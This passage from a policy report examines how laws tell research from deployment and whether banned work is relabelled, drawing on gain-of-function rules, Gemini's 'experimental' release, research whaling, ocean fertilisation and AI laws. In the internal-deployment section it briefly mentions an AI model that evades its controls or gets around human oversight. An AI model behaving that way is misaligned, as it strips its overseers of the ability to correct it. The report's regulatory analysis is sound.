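In TIA's case, legislators wrote the exception into a ban. The 2017 rule on pathogen research similarly excluded vaccine work and surveillance. The health department's version, HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), lists the "generation of high growth strains" for vaccines among the activities exempt from department-level review, along with sampling and sequencing for surveillance.

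There were practical reasons for this. Vaccine makers need viruses that grow well in cells, and they would otherwise have had to consider department-level review for some fairly routine steps. *White House seeks input on tightening* (2023) gives another example, in which company researchers put the surface proteins of new COVID-19 variants onto the original virus to test whether existing vaccines would still work. A long review of that experiment during a pandemic could lead to more deaths.

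The exclusion was a problem because it depended on the activity and not on the resulting pathogen. If two laboratories made the same virus by the same method, only the one not developing a vaccine would have to send its proposal for review.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, objected to this in January 2023. NSABB (2023) said reviewers should ask whether work could produce a pathogen with the dangerous characteristics, whatever the experimental method. It recommended removing the "blanket exclusions" and creating an urgent review for research critical to public health or national security. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that the panel approved its recommendations unanimously.

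Outside scientists disagreed about the change. In NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), the virologist Jeremy Kamil argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature, not laboratories, and urged great caution about the recommendation because the country needs effective surveillance for new variants. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the focus on the expected end state of the work. Their concerns are compatible if the urgent review is quick enough. The U.S. Government offered expedited review in its July 2026 policy, but only for research whose potential benefits exceed its potential risks.

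This episode is weak evidence of relabelling. NSABB found a flaw in the rule but named no project that misused it. A company that developed a vaccine and relied on the exclusion was using the rule as its drafters intended. A laboratory that merely added the word "vaccine" to a proposal would have been relabelling, but the department was unlikely to hear of it because funding agencies only referred projects they thought were covered. The absence of known cases is therefore very little evidence that none happened.

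### Was the Wuhan research gain-of-function?

From 2014, NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there built hybrid viruses by giving WIV1, a bat coronavirus they could grow in the laboratory, the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. The spike protein determines which cells a coronavirus can enter. In one experiment on mice engineered to carry a human receptor, those infected with a hybrid became sicker than those infected with WIV1 itself.

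Anthony Fauci, who then led NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate in May 2021 that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. The two men defined "gain-of-function" differently, and whether NIH funded such research depends on which definition is used.

| Definition | Did it cover the hybrid viruses? |
|---|---|
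| General scientific usage: giving an organism a new or stronger trait | Yes |
| The 2014 funding pause: work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals through the air | NIH decided in 2016 that it did not |
| The 2017 framework: enhanced pathogens likely to be highly transmissible and virulent in people | NIH decided that it did not, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected people |
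| The July 2026 policy: seven outcomes, with potential for serious harm to society | Possibly, once the mice had become sicker; the policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern |

At a House hearing in May 2024, Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, was asked whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan through EcoHealth. He answered, "If you're speaking about the generic term, yes, we did." He added that many laboratories do gain-of-function research in this generic sense and that the government did not regulate it.

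No public evidence shows that anyone redescribed these experiments to get them past the rules. NIH staff knew about the plan to make hybrids and asked in 2016 whether the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were unlikely to be more dangerous to people. NIH accepted this on the condition that the scientists stop work and report it if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Critics can reasonably say that NIH read its definition too narrowly, but that criticism concerns the agency's judgement, and EcoHealth had not hidden the experiment.

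The condition proved hard to enforce. In October 2021, Tabak wrote to Congress that the mouse result had been unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it right away. EcoHealth disputed this, saying it had reported the data in 2018. The health department's inspector general found in 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively, and that EcoHealth had submitted a progress report nearly two years late. In January 2025, the department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing poor oversight and reporting.

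The dispute does not settle where COVID-19 came from. NIH says that the viruses in these experiments were too different from the pandemic virus to have become it. The dispute matters for research policy because it shows that an official and a senator can disagree about whether a project is gain-of-function research and both be telling the truth, if they define the term differently. A statute that used the term without defining it would lead to the same dispute in court.

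### Google's "experimental" Gemini

Google, by contrast, described a widely available product as an experiment. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. Google had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing.

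In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 it joined other companies in committing to be open about how they handled severe risks. Both commitments were voluntary, so Google broke no law.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release experimental, a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model. Doshi said that Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, about two months before it declared general availability. Several AI policy specialists complained that the card contained too little detail for outsiders to judge the risks.

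The criticism continued in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

Google's explanation has some merit, because the company was still changing the model and companies commonly test unfinished software on willing users. A trial with a few hundred invited testers would have differed from a launch, since it would have exposed fewer people and Google could realistically have withdrawn the model. But Google released the model to anyone with a free account, so the release was not limited in any sense that matters for safety. A user who wanted help with something dangerous would have had the same model whether Google called it experimental or finished.

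This is the closest of the AI examples to relabelling, because Google itself gave the label as its reason for not yet publishing. It also shows that a label may gain a company little, since Google got a three-week delay and a good deal of bad publicity. The EU's AI Act, which covers free commercial releases, would probably not have allowed even that delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so nobody tested the argument on this release.

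### Computer-vision papers and surveillance patents

These disputes all concern single projects, but one large study follows a whole field from its publications towards its uses. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They analysed more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia (2025). The papers came from a long-running academic conference, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, and the team linked them to later patents that drew on them.

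The team closely read a random subset of 100 papers and patents and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. In the larger collection, the number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to a passage quoted in LatestLY's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds*.

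Kalluri (2023), an earlier version of the study whose sample and figures differ from those in the published paper, reports that computer-vision research fed into more than 11,000 surveillance patents. Among institutions whose papers had led to any patents, 74% had most of those papers used in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83% of countries and 70% of subfields. The figure for institutions leaves out those with no patented research and, for the rest, counts only the papers that led to patents, so it does not show that 74% of institutions work mainly on surveillance.

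The published study also found that papers often describe people as "objects", which obscures the research's potential for surveillance. Birhane says that the field has made "object" an umbrella term that is often synonymous with "people". Someone could read a paper on tracking objects in video without noticing that the objects were pedestrians.

At least some of this has an innocent explanation. Computer-vision researchers build general methods that can find a car, a chair or a person, and they usually call the task "object detection". The term was in use long before anyone proposed to regulate such work, so researchers can hardly have chosen it to escape regulation. But the effect on a reviewer may be the same as if they had. A committee that looked for surveillance research by reading titles and abstracts would miss a lot of it.

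The patent figures also have limits. Companies patent many things that they never build, and a patent can draw on a paper without depending on it. Extracting data about people is not always surveillance, since a driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them. The fivefold rise is in absolute numbers, and the conference itself grew several times over in the same decades.

None of the research was prohibited, so the study has not found relabelling. It does show that surveillance was a common enough use of computer vision research as a whole that a funder could have expected it, even though the uses of a single paper are often unpredictable. This weakens the product-first argument that regulators can wait for a product because nobody can tell in advance where research will lead. The finding supports asking questions earlier, but it does not show which papers a reviewer should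 have stopped.

### How often does it happen?

Nobody has measured whether prohibited work comes back under another name. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) classify the ways companies might follow the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose, and note that little such avoidance had yet been documented.

Counting the known cases could give a number that is too low or too high. The continuation of TIA's work became public because somebody gave a reporter documents, and the Wuhan grants attracted scrutiny because of a pandemic. Relabelling that succeeded quietly would be missing from the count. Journalists and politicians also have reason to describe an ordinary disagreement over definitions as a cover-up, which can inflate the count.

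How much the rate of relabelling matters depends on the harm. If relabelling lets a few companies publish their paperwork late, a rate of one in a hundred is tolerable. MIRI's researchers, who believe a single secret superintelligence project could be fatal, would not be reassured by one in ten thousand. The rate matters most to people choosing between product rules and carry-through rules for serious but survivable risks.

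For federally funded biology, audits of the written denials that researchers must now make under the July 2026 policy would give the most direct evidence. Auditors would need to draw the denials at random and judge the methods without seeing the title or stated purpose. If they checked 300 denials and found no false ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were false, assuming they recognise every false denial. If they caught only half, the limit would rise to about 2 in 100.

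A false denial isn't necessarily relabelling, because some researchers will have made honest mistakes. To separate the two, somebody would have to compare proposals over time. Funding agencies hold applications from the same laboratories before and after the pause of 2014, and they will soon hold a similar set from either side of the 2026 policy. There are three patterns to look for:

- The title and purpose change but the experiments stay the same, which suggests relabelling.
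- The experiments themselves change, so the rule has probably worked.
- The proposal disappears, in which case the investigators would have to find out whether the laboratory dropped the work or continued it with private money.

They would also need a comparison group from a field the rule did not affect, because scientists routinely rewrite their proposals to suit what funders currently want. After 2020, for example, a great many scientists added a paragraph about pandemics to their proposals without trying to evade any rule.

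For AI companies, the useful records are easier to collect. A regulator could ask each developer when a model first became available to its own staff, to invited testers and to the public, how many people used it at each stage, what the company called the release, and when it published the safety documentation. Data from a few dozen releases would show whether models labelled "experimental" have fewer users than finished ones, and whether companies consistently publish their safety documentation later. Companies already have all of this information but publish only some of it, and the figures for internal use are the hardest for an outsider to get.

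Neither method works for classified programmes. Outsiders cannot sample projects whose names are secret, so only legislators and inspectors with clearance could compare the old contracts with the new ones. In TIA's case, a journalist ended up making that comparison more than two years after the vote.

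## Can the law tell research from deployment?

Investigators can compare proposals from before and after a rule change, but a regulator often has to judge a single project while the people running it insist it is research. Courts and agencies have faced this problem with whale hunts, ocean experiments, medical tests and influenza viruses. Their better decisions relied on facts that relabelling can't change, such as the project's size, who paid for it and what happened to the results.

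### Japan's research whaling

The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But Article VIII of the commission's 1946 convention lets any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and the permit holders may sell the meat. Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Its whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 Japan started a larger programme, JARPA II, with yearly targets of about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

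Australia, which took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling in 2010, proposed four marks of genuine research: a defined and achievable question, appropriate methods that killed whales only as a last resort, peer review, and no harm to whale stocks. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court thought these criteria described well-run science rather than the meaning of the treaty, and it declined to write its own definition of research.

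The judges asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated objectives. They did not rate the importance of those objectives or need to uncover anyone's private motives. Officials could have other reasons for wanting a hunt, but those reasons could not justify killing more whales than the research required. Under this test, the stated purpose becomes the standard for judging the project, and Japan had chosen that purpose itself.

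| Feature of JARPA II | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| Killing whales | Reasonable for some of the data, but Japan showed no studies of whether other methods could replace part of the catch |
| Minke target | About double the target in the earlier programme's last years, although the two programmes had similar aims |
| Fin and humpback targets | Too small to produce the information needed, by Japan's own calculations |
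| Actual catch | 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks; the minke catch fell from 853 in the first season to 103 in 2012–13 |
| Response to the shortfall | Japan changed neither its objectives nor its targets |
| End date | None |
| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers after about 3,600 minke whales, neither related to the programme's objectives |
| Work with other researchers | Less than the judges expected for a programme on the Antarctic ecosystem |

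The most damaging evidence was that Japan caught far fewer whales than its targets called for. Japan said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller number, which suggested that it had never needed the higher targets. Protest ships had disrupted the hunt, so a sincere research team might also have missed its targets, but it would probably have revised its plan after several such seasons.

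By twelve votes to four, the judges found that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. They accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could "broadly be characterized as scientific research", but the programme failed because the research did not explain the size and design of the hunt. This distinction matters for relabelling because a company can easily hire some scientists and collect some data to pass off a product as research.

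Japan stopped JARPA II, but in 2015 it launched a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine living resources. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, ended its Antarctic hunt and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The judges had identified the problem accurately, but their ruling came more than 26 years after the first research season, and they could not stop a state from leaving the convention.

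A national regulator could apply the same test to a company without these difficulties, because a company cannot opt out of a court's jurisdiction. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it wanted feedback. A regulator could ask what Google hoped to learn, how many users it needed to learn it, and whether it changed anything in response. Feedback from a few thousand people might answer most of a developer's questions, and Google would find it hard to show that its research required giving access to anyone with a free account.

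### Experiments in fertilising the ocean

The whaling judges examined a programme that had been running for years, but governments that regulate ocean fertilisation try to apply a similar test before a project starts. Ocean fertilisation usually means adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, cover the practice. According to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), the treaties' members decided that research may fall outside the definition of dumping, but that deployment counts as dumping and "should not be allowed".

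Anyone who wants to fertilise the ocean therefore has a strong reason to call the project research. In the IMO's *Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010), published by the International Maritime Organization, the members set four criteria that a proposal should meet:

- The project answers questions that will add to scientific knowledge, and the proposal explains why other methods could not reasonably do so.
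- Economic interests do not influence the project, and nobody makes a financial gain directly from the experiment or its outcomes.
- Other scientists review the proposal, and the public can see the outcome of the review if the project goes ahead.
- The researchers commit to publishing their results in peer-reviewed journals and to releasing the data by a set time.

A proposal that fails any of these four tests must be revised before it can proceed. One that passes them all still needs an environmental assessment, which covers the size of the fertilised area, the substances involved, the wider region they might affect and the plan for monitoring. Officials can then approve the work, but only for a defined place and period. A project must therefore be genuine research to get permission, whereas under the EU's AI Act genuine research doesn't need permission.

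The second criterion is the most useful against relabelling, because payments leave records. It exempts payment for services that support the experiment and future income from patented technology, so a ship owner can charge for the voyage and an inventor can hope to license the method later. But a company cannot sell carbon credits for the carbon its experiment removed, because it would be making money from the intervention itself. The distinction is sensible, although the patent exception leaves researchers with a financial interest in a favourable result. The criterion also excludes an honest experiment that has no other source of funding.

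The framework works only if somebody applies it. In 2012 a company owned by a Haida village in western Canada put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. Its backers said they wanted to restore salmon and study the plankton, and also hoped to sell carbon credits. They would have struggled to meet the second criterion, but they did not submit the project for assessment, and officials investigated only after the iron was in the water.

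The treaty's members tried to make the rules binding the following year. The IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013) would oblige governments to forbid ocean fertilisation unless an assessment finds that it is "legitimate scientific research". It repeats the bar on direct financial gain and adds that researchers must have the money for the whole project before they begin. The funding requirement would make it harder to start an experiment and finance the rest by selling credits.

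The amendment is not in force. Two-thirds of the London Protocol's members must accept it first, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, which describes an earlier amendment under the same procedure. The Protocol has more than 50 members, and OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) counts nine acceptances in 13 years. The 2008 and 2010 resolutions still apply, but they are not binding in the way a treaty is. Some governments have acted alone. Germany prohibits all marine geoengineering except ocean fertilisation for research, and the Netherlands requires officials to use the treaties' assessment frameworks.

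Even if the amendment entered into force, governments would have to restrict only the activities listed in its annex, and ocean fertilisation is the only one listed. People often suppose it would cover more. The IMO's *Marine geoengineering*, for example, mistakenly describes the annex as a "positive list" of permitted methods and says that it prohibits all others.

Companies have since moved on to other methods, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater or sinking seaweed. OSPAR, the commission through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic, reports that by 2025 more than 50 start-ups worldwide were working on using the ocean to remove carbon. It cites a German Environment Agency study that found that many activities blurred the line between research and deployment, with companies already marketing or pre-selling carbon credits. The largest projects may also consist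 of several trials under different national authorities, with each authority seeing only its own part.

Most of these projects would probably have difficulty meeting the financial criterion, so the framework does include the right warning sign, but its list is out of date. In 2023 the treaties' members said that all marine geoengineering other than legitimate research should be deferred, but that statement is not binding either.

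### Goods sold "for research use only"

American regulators have more experience of checking a research label against a seller's behaviour. Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, among other purposes. Companies often sell laboratory chemicals and instruments labelled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A company that uses this label properly does not need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the product.

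Regulators can look beyond the label when distinguishing research from deployment. The FDA's rules define intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer it from advertising, what sales staff say, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. A company's private plans matter less than what a customer would reasonably conclude from its conduct. The EU's AI Act relies more on the provider's own documents.

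In 2010, for example, the FDA wrote to Illumina about a gene-reading chip that the company labelled for research use only. Illumina was supplying the chip to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold genetic health tests to the public. The agency looked at who was buying the chip and what they did with it, and told Illumina that the chip needed clearance or approval for that use.

The difficult question is what a seller must do on learning that customers are ignoring the label. In 2011 the FDA proposed that manufacturers stop selling research products to laboratories they knew were using them to diagnose patients. Laboratories and manufacturers objected, partly because a hospital laboratory may use the same chemicals for both research and patient testing. In its final guidance, in 2013, the FDA dropped the idea and told officials to consider the circumstances as a whole. Warning signs include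 a manufacturer providing instructions for interpreting a patient's result or technical help with setting up a clinical test.

This approach works best against sellers who need to advertise. The FDA applies an equivalent rule to drugs, and in December 2024 it sent warning letters to several online sellers of semaglutide and similar weight-loss drugs. The sellers had labelled their vials for research purposes only, but the FDA quoted passages from their websites that described the drugs' effects on people. A seller who says less and relies on word of mouth leaves much less evidence.

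The rule also applies only where device law does. Clinical laboratories often build their own tests from research chemicals. The FDA tried to regulate those tests as devices in 2024, but a federal court in Texas ruled the following year that they are professional services. The chemical maker can therefore comply with its label while a laboratory uses the product to test patients. In the molecule-design example, the same could happen if the spin-out company sold access for research only and a customer used the designs in a commercial drug.

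### Export controls on publications and laboratory access

Export law makes the research exemption harder to apply, because sharing knowledge can count as an export. European export law exempts "basic scientific research". The Norwegian foreign ministry's guide, *Veileder for eksport av teknologi* (Utenriksdepartementet, 2025), also defines this as work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. Everything else counts as applied research.

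The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier tested the limits of this exemption. In 2011 his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. He wanted to publish the methods in the American journal *Science*. The Dutch government said that publishing them would count as exporting controlled technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest, got the licence in April 2012 and published the paper that June.

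Erasmus then challenged the licence requirement, but a district court sided with the government in 2013. It held that the team had a practical aim, to make the virus transmissible through the air, and that the paper included information that was not already public. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question, because Erasmus had received its licence and no longer had enough at stake. European law is still unsettled on whether such a paper is basic research.

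The disagreement was probably unavoidable under that definition. Fouchier could truthfully say that the aim was to learn how influenza adapts to mammals, and the government that it was to produce a virus with a particular trait. Most experiments have both an immediate technical goal and a broader scientific one, so the legal outcome depends on which goal the judge considers primary.

US export rules avoid much of this argument by exempting "fundamental research", which scientists must intend to publish and must not have agreed to restrict for commercial or national security reasons. An official can check both conditions by reading the contract and the publication plan. But the test gives researchers a reason to publish everything, even when publication is dangerous. In the H5N1 case, US advisers first recommended removing the methods from the papers and sharing those details only with approved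 scientists. Export law complicated that plan, because information that researchers agreed to restrict could lose its exemption.

Between late 2018 and early 2019, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology let four visiting doctoral students from Iran use a scanning electron microscope without an export licence. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Norwegian court convicts scientist who let Iranian students use microscope*, the trial judges found that the students could have studied metal alloys of possible military use with the microscope. They sentenced the professor to eight months in prison.

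The professor won on appeal after four years of legal proceedings. The ministry's guide says the appeal court accepted that giving the students access and guidance was technical assistance, but found that anyone could learn to use such a microscope from public sources. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* says the court also relied on the exemption for basic research. The trial judges had considered what somebody might do with the instrument, while the appeal court asked what knowledge the students had gained that they could not get elsewhere. The appeal court's question is narrower and much easier to answer from evidence.

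Norway controlled the microscope under its sanctions on Iran, not under its general list of dual-use goods. For goods on that list, the guide says that ordinary use of an instrument does not need a licence, but research on a material might. Students who use a supercomputer, for example, do not learn how to build one. If they use a listed instrument to develop a controlled aluminium alloy, the university must consider the controls on the alloy and whether the exemption for basic research applies.

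Norwegian officials use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed, to decide whether work is basic. They normally exempt levels 1 and 2, which cover basic principles and early concepts. They decide case by case on levels 3 and 4, where researchers test a concept in the laboratory. The exemption does not apply from level 5 upwards.

The officials assess each activity separately, which prevents a university from hiding development inside a larger research project. The guide describes a level 1 soil study in which a visiting scientist spends 20% of the time improving a controlled instrument, which is level 6 work. The soil study is exempt, but the instrument work is not. The ministry concedes that assessing activities separately can be demanding because projects change.

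Readiness levels measure how close a technology is to use, which helps separate research from deployment, but they do not measure danger. Fouchier's experiment and the Australian mousepox experiment would both have been at a low level. The scale also suits hardware better than software. An engineer may need years to turn a concept into a working sensor, but an AI company can move a model from laboratory testing to daily use in an afternoon without changing it.

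### AI models at work inside the company

The line between research and deployment is hardest for AI law to draw when a company deploys a model internally. The company might use its newest model for months to write software, find security flaws or design the next model before any customer sees it. If the model makes a serious error or evades its controls, the damage may spread well beyond the company.

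Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act often applies even to systems used only inside the company that developed them, because putting a system into service includes a developer's own use. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reads the Act as exempting a system during training and testing, but not once staff start using it for real work. A foreign developer could also be covered if its European staff used the output of a system running abroad.

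The main exception would be the Act's exemption for models whose "sole purpose" is research. Apollo thinks this covers a model that simulates how a fruit fly moves, or one that researchers build to study how models work. It would not cover a model that helps develop a company's next product, because that model has a commercial use, even though the company might also call this work "AI research".

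Apollo borrows this distinction partly from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which sets limits on weight and time that officials can check without deciding how scientific the work is. REACH treats experiments as scientific research only if they take place under controlled conditions and involve less than one tonne of a substance a year. Companies doing product-oriented research can get a temporary exemption from registration, normally for five years.

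Apollo acknowledges that whether the AI Act applies to internal use remains an open question, and general-purpose models are the most doubtful case. The Act refers to "putting into service" for AI systems but not for these models. Apollo answers that companies nearly always build such a model into a system before their staff use it, and that Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. But the same recital says the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that its coding assistant fits this description, but the argument would be weak if the assistant wrote most of the code in a product the company sells.

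California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, directly addresses internal use. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

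SB 53 still treats outside release as a separate event. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, and deployment means making it available to a third party. Supplying a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception protects genuine testing, but it gives companies a reason to describe early customers as evaluators. The judges' question in the whaling case would help detect this, since an evaluation needs a plan and a reasonable number of testers.

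SB 53 has no general exemption for universities, but few could afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover. The molecule-design model would fall well below the law's compute threshold, since even ESM3 took only about 1% of that much compute to train.

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment to include using a model as well as supplying it to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation. It exempted accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were engaging in academic research. The exemption depended on the activity rather than the institution, so a university could not claim it for selling access to a model.

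Under the June text, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient would take on the developer's duties. That would stop a company from avoiding the law by buying a finished model. But universities usually keep ownership of their inventions and license them to spin-out companies, so the clause would miss the most common kind of transfer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, with duties starting in January 2027. The June text is therefore more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to New York's current requirements.

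| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Probably covered, on Apollo's reading | Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks | Counts as deployment, except for training and evaluation |
| Academic research | Exempt if it is the sole purpose | No separate exemption | Universities exempt for academic research |
| Model leaves a university | Company has duties once it supplies the model commercially | Duties fall mainly on whoever trained the model | Recipient takes on the duties if it gets all the rights |

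### Which facts separate the two best

No single fact identifies deployment in all these cases, but some are much better evidence than others. Real-world effects are the best place to start, so a regulator can first ask whether anyone acts on the system's output for a purpose other than studying the system. A hospital is doing research if it compares a model's diagnoses with its doctors' decisions, but it has deployed the model once it treats patients based on those diagnoses. The same question applies inside an AI company, where engineers either examine the code a model writes as test results or put it into software that people use. It also covers trials that affect people directly, such as recording patients without their knowledge.

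Scale is almost as useful if the regulator compares it with the stated research question. An absolute limit, like the one tonne in REACH, is easier to enforce but has to suit the technology. For AI, the number of people using a system and the number of tasks it performs are better measures than the size of the training run, because a scientist may need a very large model for a genuine experiment. The whaling case shows that a regulator should look at both the targets and the actual numbers, and at what the researchers do when they differ.

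Who the users are matters more than how many there are, though counting them is simple. Fifty testers following a written plan are taking part in research, but 50 employees who rely on the system for their ordinary work are not, so a regulator should count staff as users. Open access is a strong sign of deployment because the developer no longer chooses who uses the system or what they do with it.

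Payment is weaker evidence of deployment than people often assume. A company that charges for a system's ordinary use, or sells carbon credits from an experiment, has probably gone beyond research. But the absence of payment is weak evidence of research, as the free version of Gemini shows, and income alone did not decide the whaling case. The London Protocol's approach is the most precise because it distinguishes between income from the activity itself and income from the knowledge it produces.

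Reversibility is a poor way to tell research from deployment. A company can withdraw an online service that has millions of users, but a scientist who publishes a model's weights alongside a paper can never withdraw them. Reversibility is more useful for deciding when to review a project. A regulator can reasonably wait to see the results of a step that can be undone, but somebody needs to examine an irreversible one beforehand, even when it is plainly research.

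Fouchier's experiment shows the limits of all these tests. It had a small team, no customers and no product, and it resulted in a scientific paper. A regulator who applied the tests honestly would therefore classify it as research, even though this would not make the virus any less dangerous.

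## Do the controls reduce risk, and what do they cost?

A regulator who classified every project correctly would still need to know whether controlling those projects does any good. People who want to leave research free assume that controls prevent little harm and block useful work, while those who would extend the controls, or ban outcomes outright, assume that the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks. There is fairly good evidence about compliance, such as how many projects stopped, but much less evidence that anyone is safer as a result, and hardly anyone has measured the drawbacks.

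### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH let ten of them resume while the pause was still in force, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS researchers mostly wanted a strain that sickens mice, which they needed to test drugs and vaccines. The pause evidently covered too many projects at first, though officials corrected much of the mistake.

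The 21 projects include only those that NIH judged the pause to cover. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that grant managers referred EcoHealth's plans to an internal committee, which let them proceed. The plans included hybrids built on the MERS virus, one of the three viruses the pause named.

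After NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, the remaining projects could apply for review under the health department's new framework. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose Wisconsin laboratory had published one of the two disputed H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012, planned to propose experiments his team could not do during the pause. The department approved influenza projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups in 2018, and the public learned of the approvals from *Science* magazine the following year. The pause therefore delayed some of the most disputed work by about four years.

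It is hard to say whether the pause made anyone safer. Steenhuysen (2017) reports in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* that it followed safety breaches at federal laboratories handling anthrax and bird flu. But Burki notes that none of the widely publicised accidents of 2014 involved gain-of-function work, so the pause would not have prevented them. Its supporters can reply that an accident with a deliberately enhanced virus could be far worse, and that stopping a few such experiments is worthwhile even if no such accident has happened yet.

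That argument is reasonable, but three years without a pandemic can't confirm it. Suppose these experiments had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic, which most virologists would consider very high. Even without a pause, the chance of three years without such a pandemic would be 97%.

### The suspensions of 2025

The next halt was broader. NIH announced in June 2025, following President Trump's order in May, that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and would suspend other projects that met the order's definition.

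OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH explains how it chose the projects. Staff at the infectious disease institute identified projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH said the staff had acted "inappropriately", and Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH therefore suspended projects that its own specialists had already cleared. The pause lasted much longer than the few weeks that would have been easy to defend as a precaution.

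Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on HIV and tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter, obtained by *Science*, in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension. A year later, when the July 2026 policy appeared, *Science* reported that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Huxiu published a full Chinese translation of the article, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

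| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspensions |
|---|---|---|
| Projects stopped | 21 | 40, by NIH's count |
| Main subjects | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | About half on tuberculosis |
| Released early | 10 | None of the 40 by July 2026 |
| Duration | Just over three years | More than a year, and still in force in September 2026 |

Tuberculosis is an odd target for a rule about catastrophic outbreaks, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. One likely reason for its prominence is that the order's definition covers making a pathogen resist treatment, and tuberculosis researchers often create resistant strains, which can be dangerous, to learn how resistance arises. The suspension of some studies of antibodies against deadly viruses is harder to explain, because those studies, according to Huxiu, did not work directly with the pathogens.

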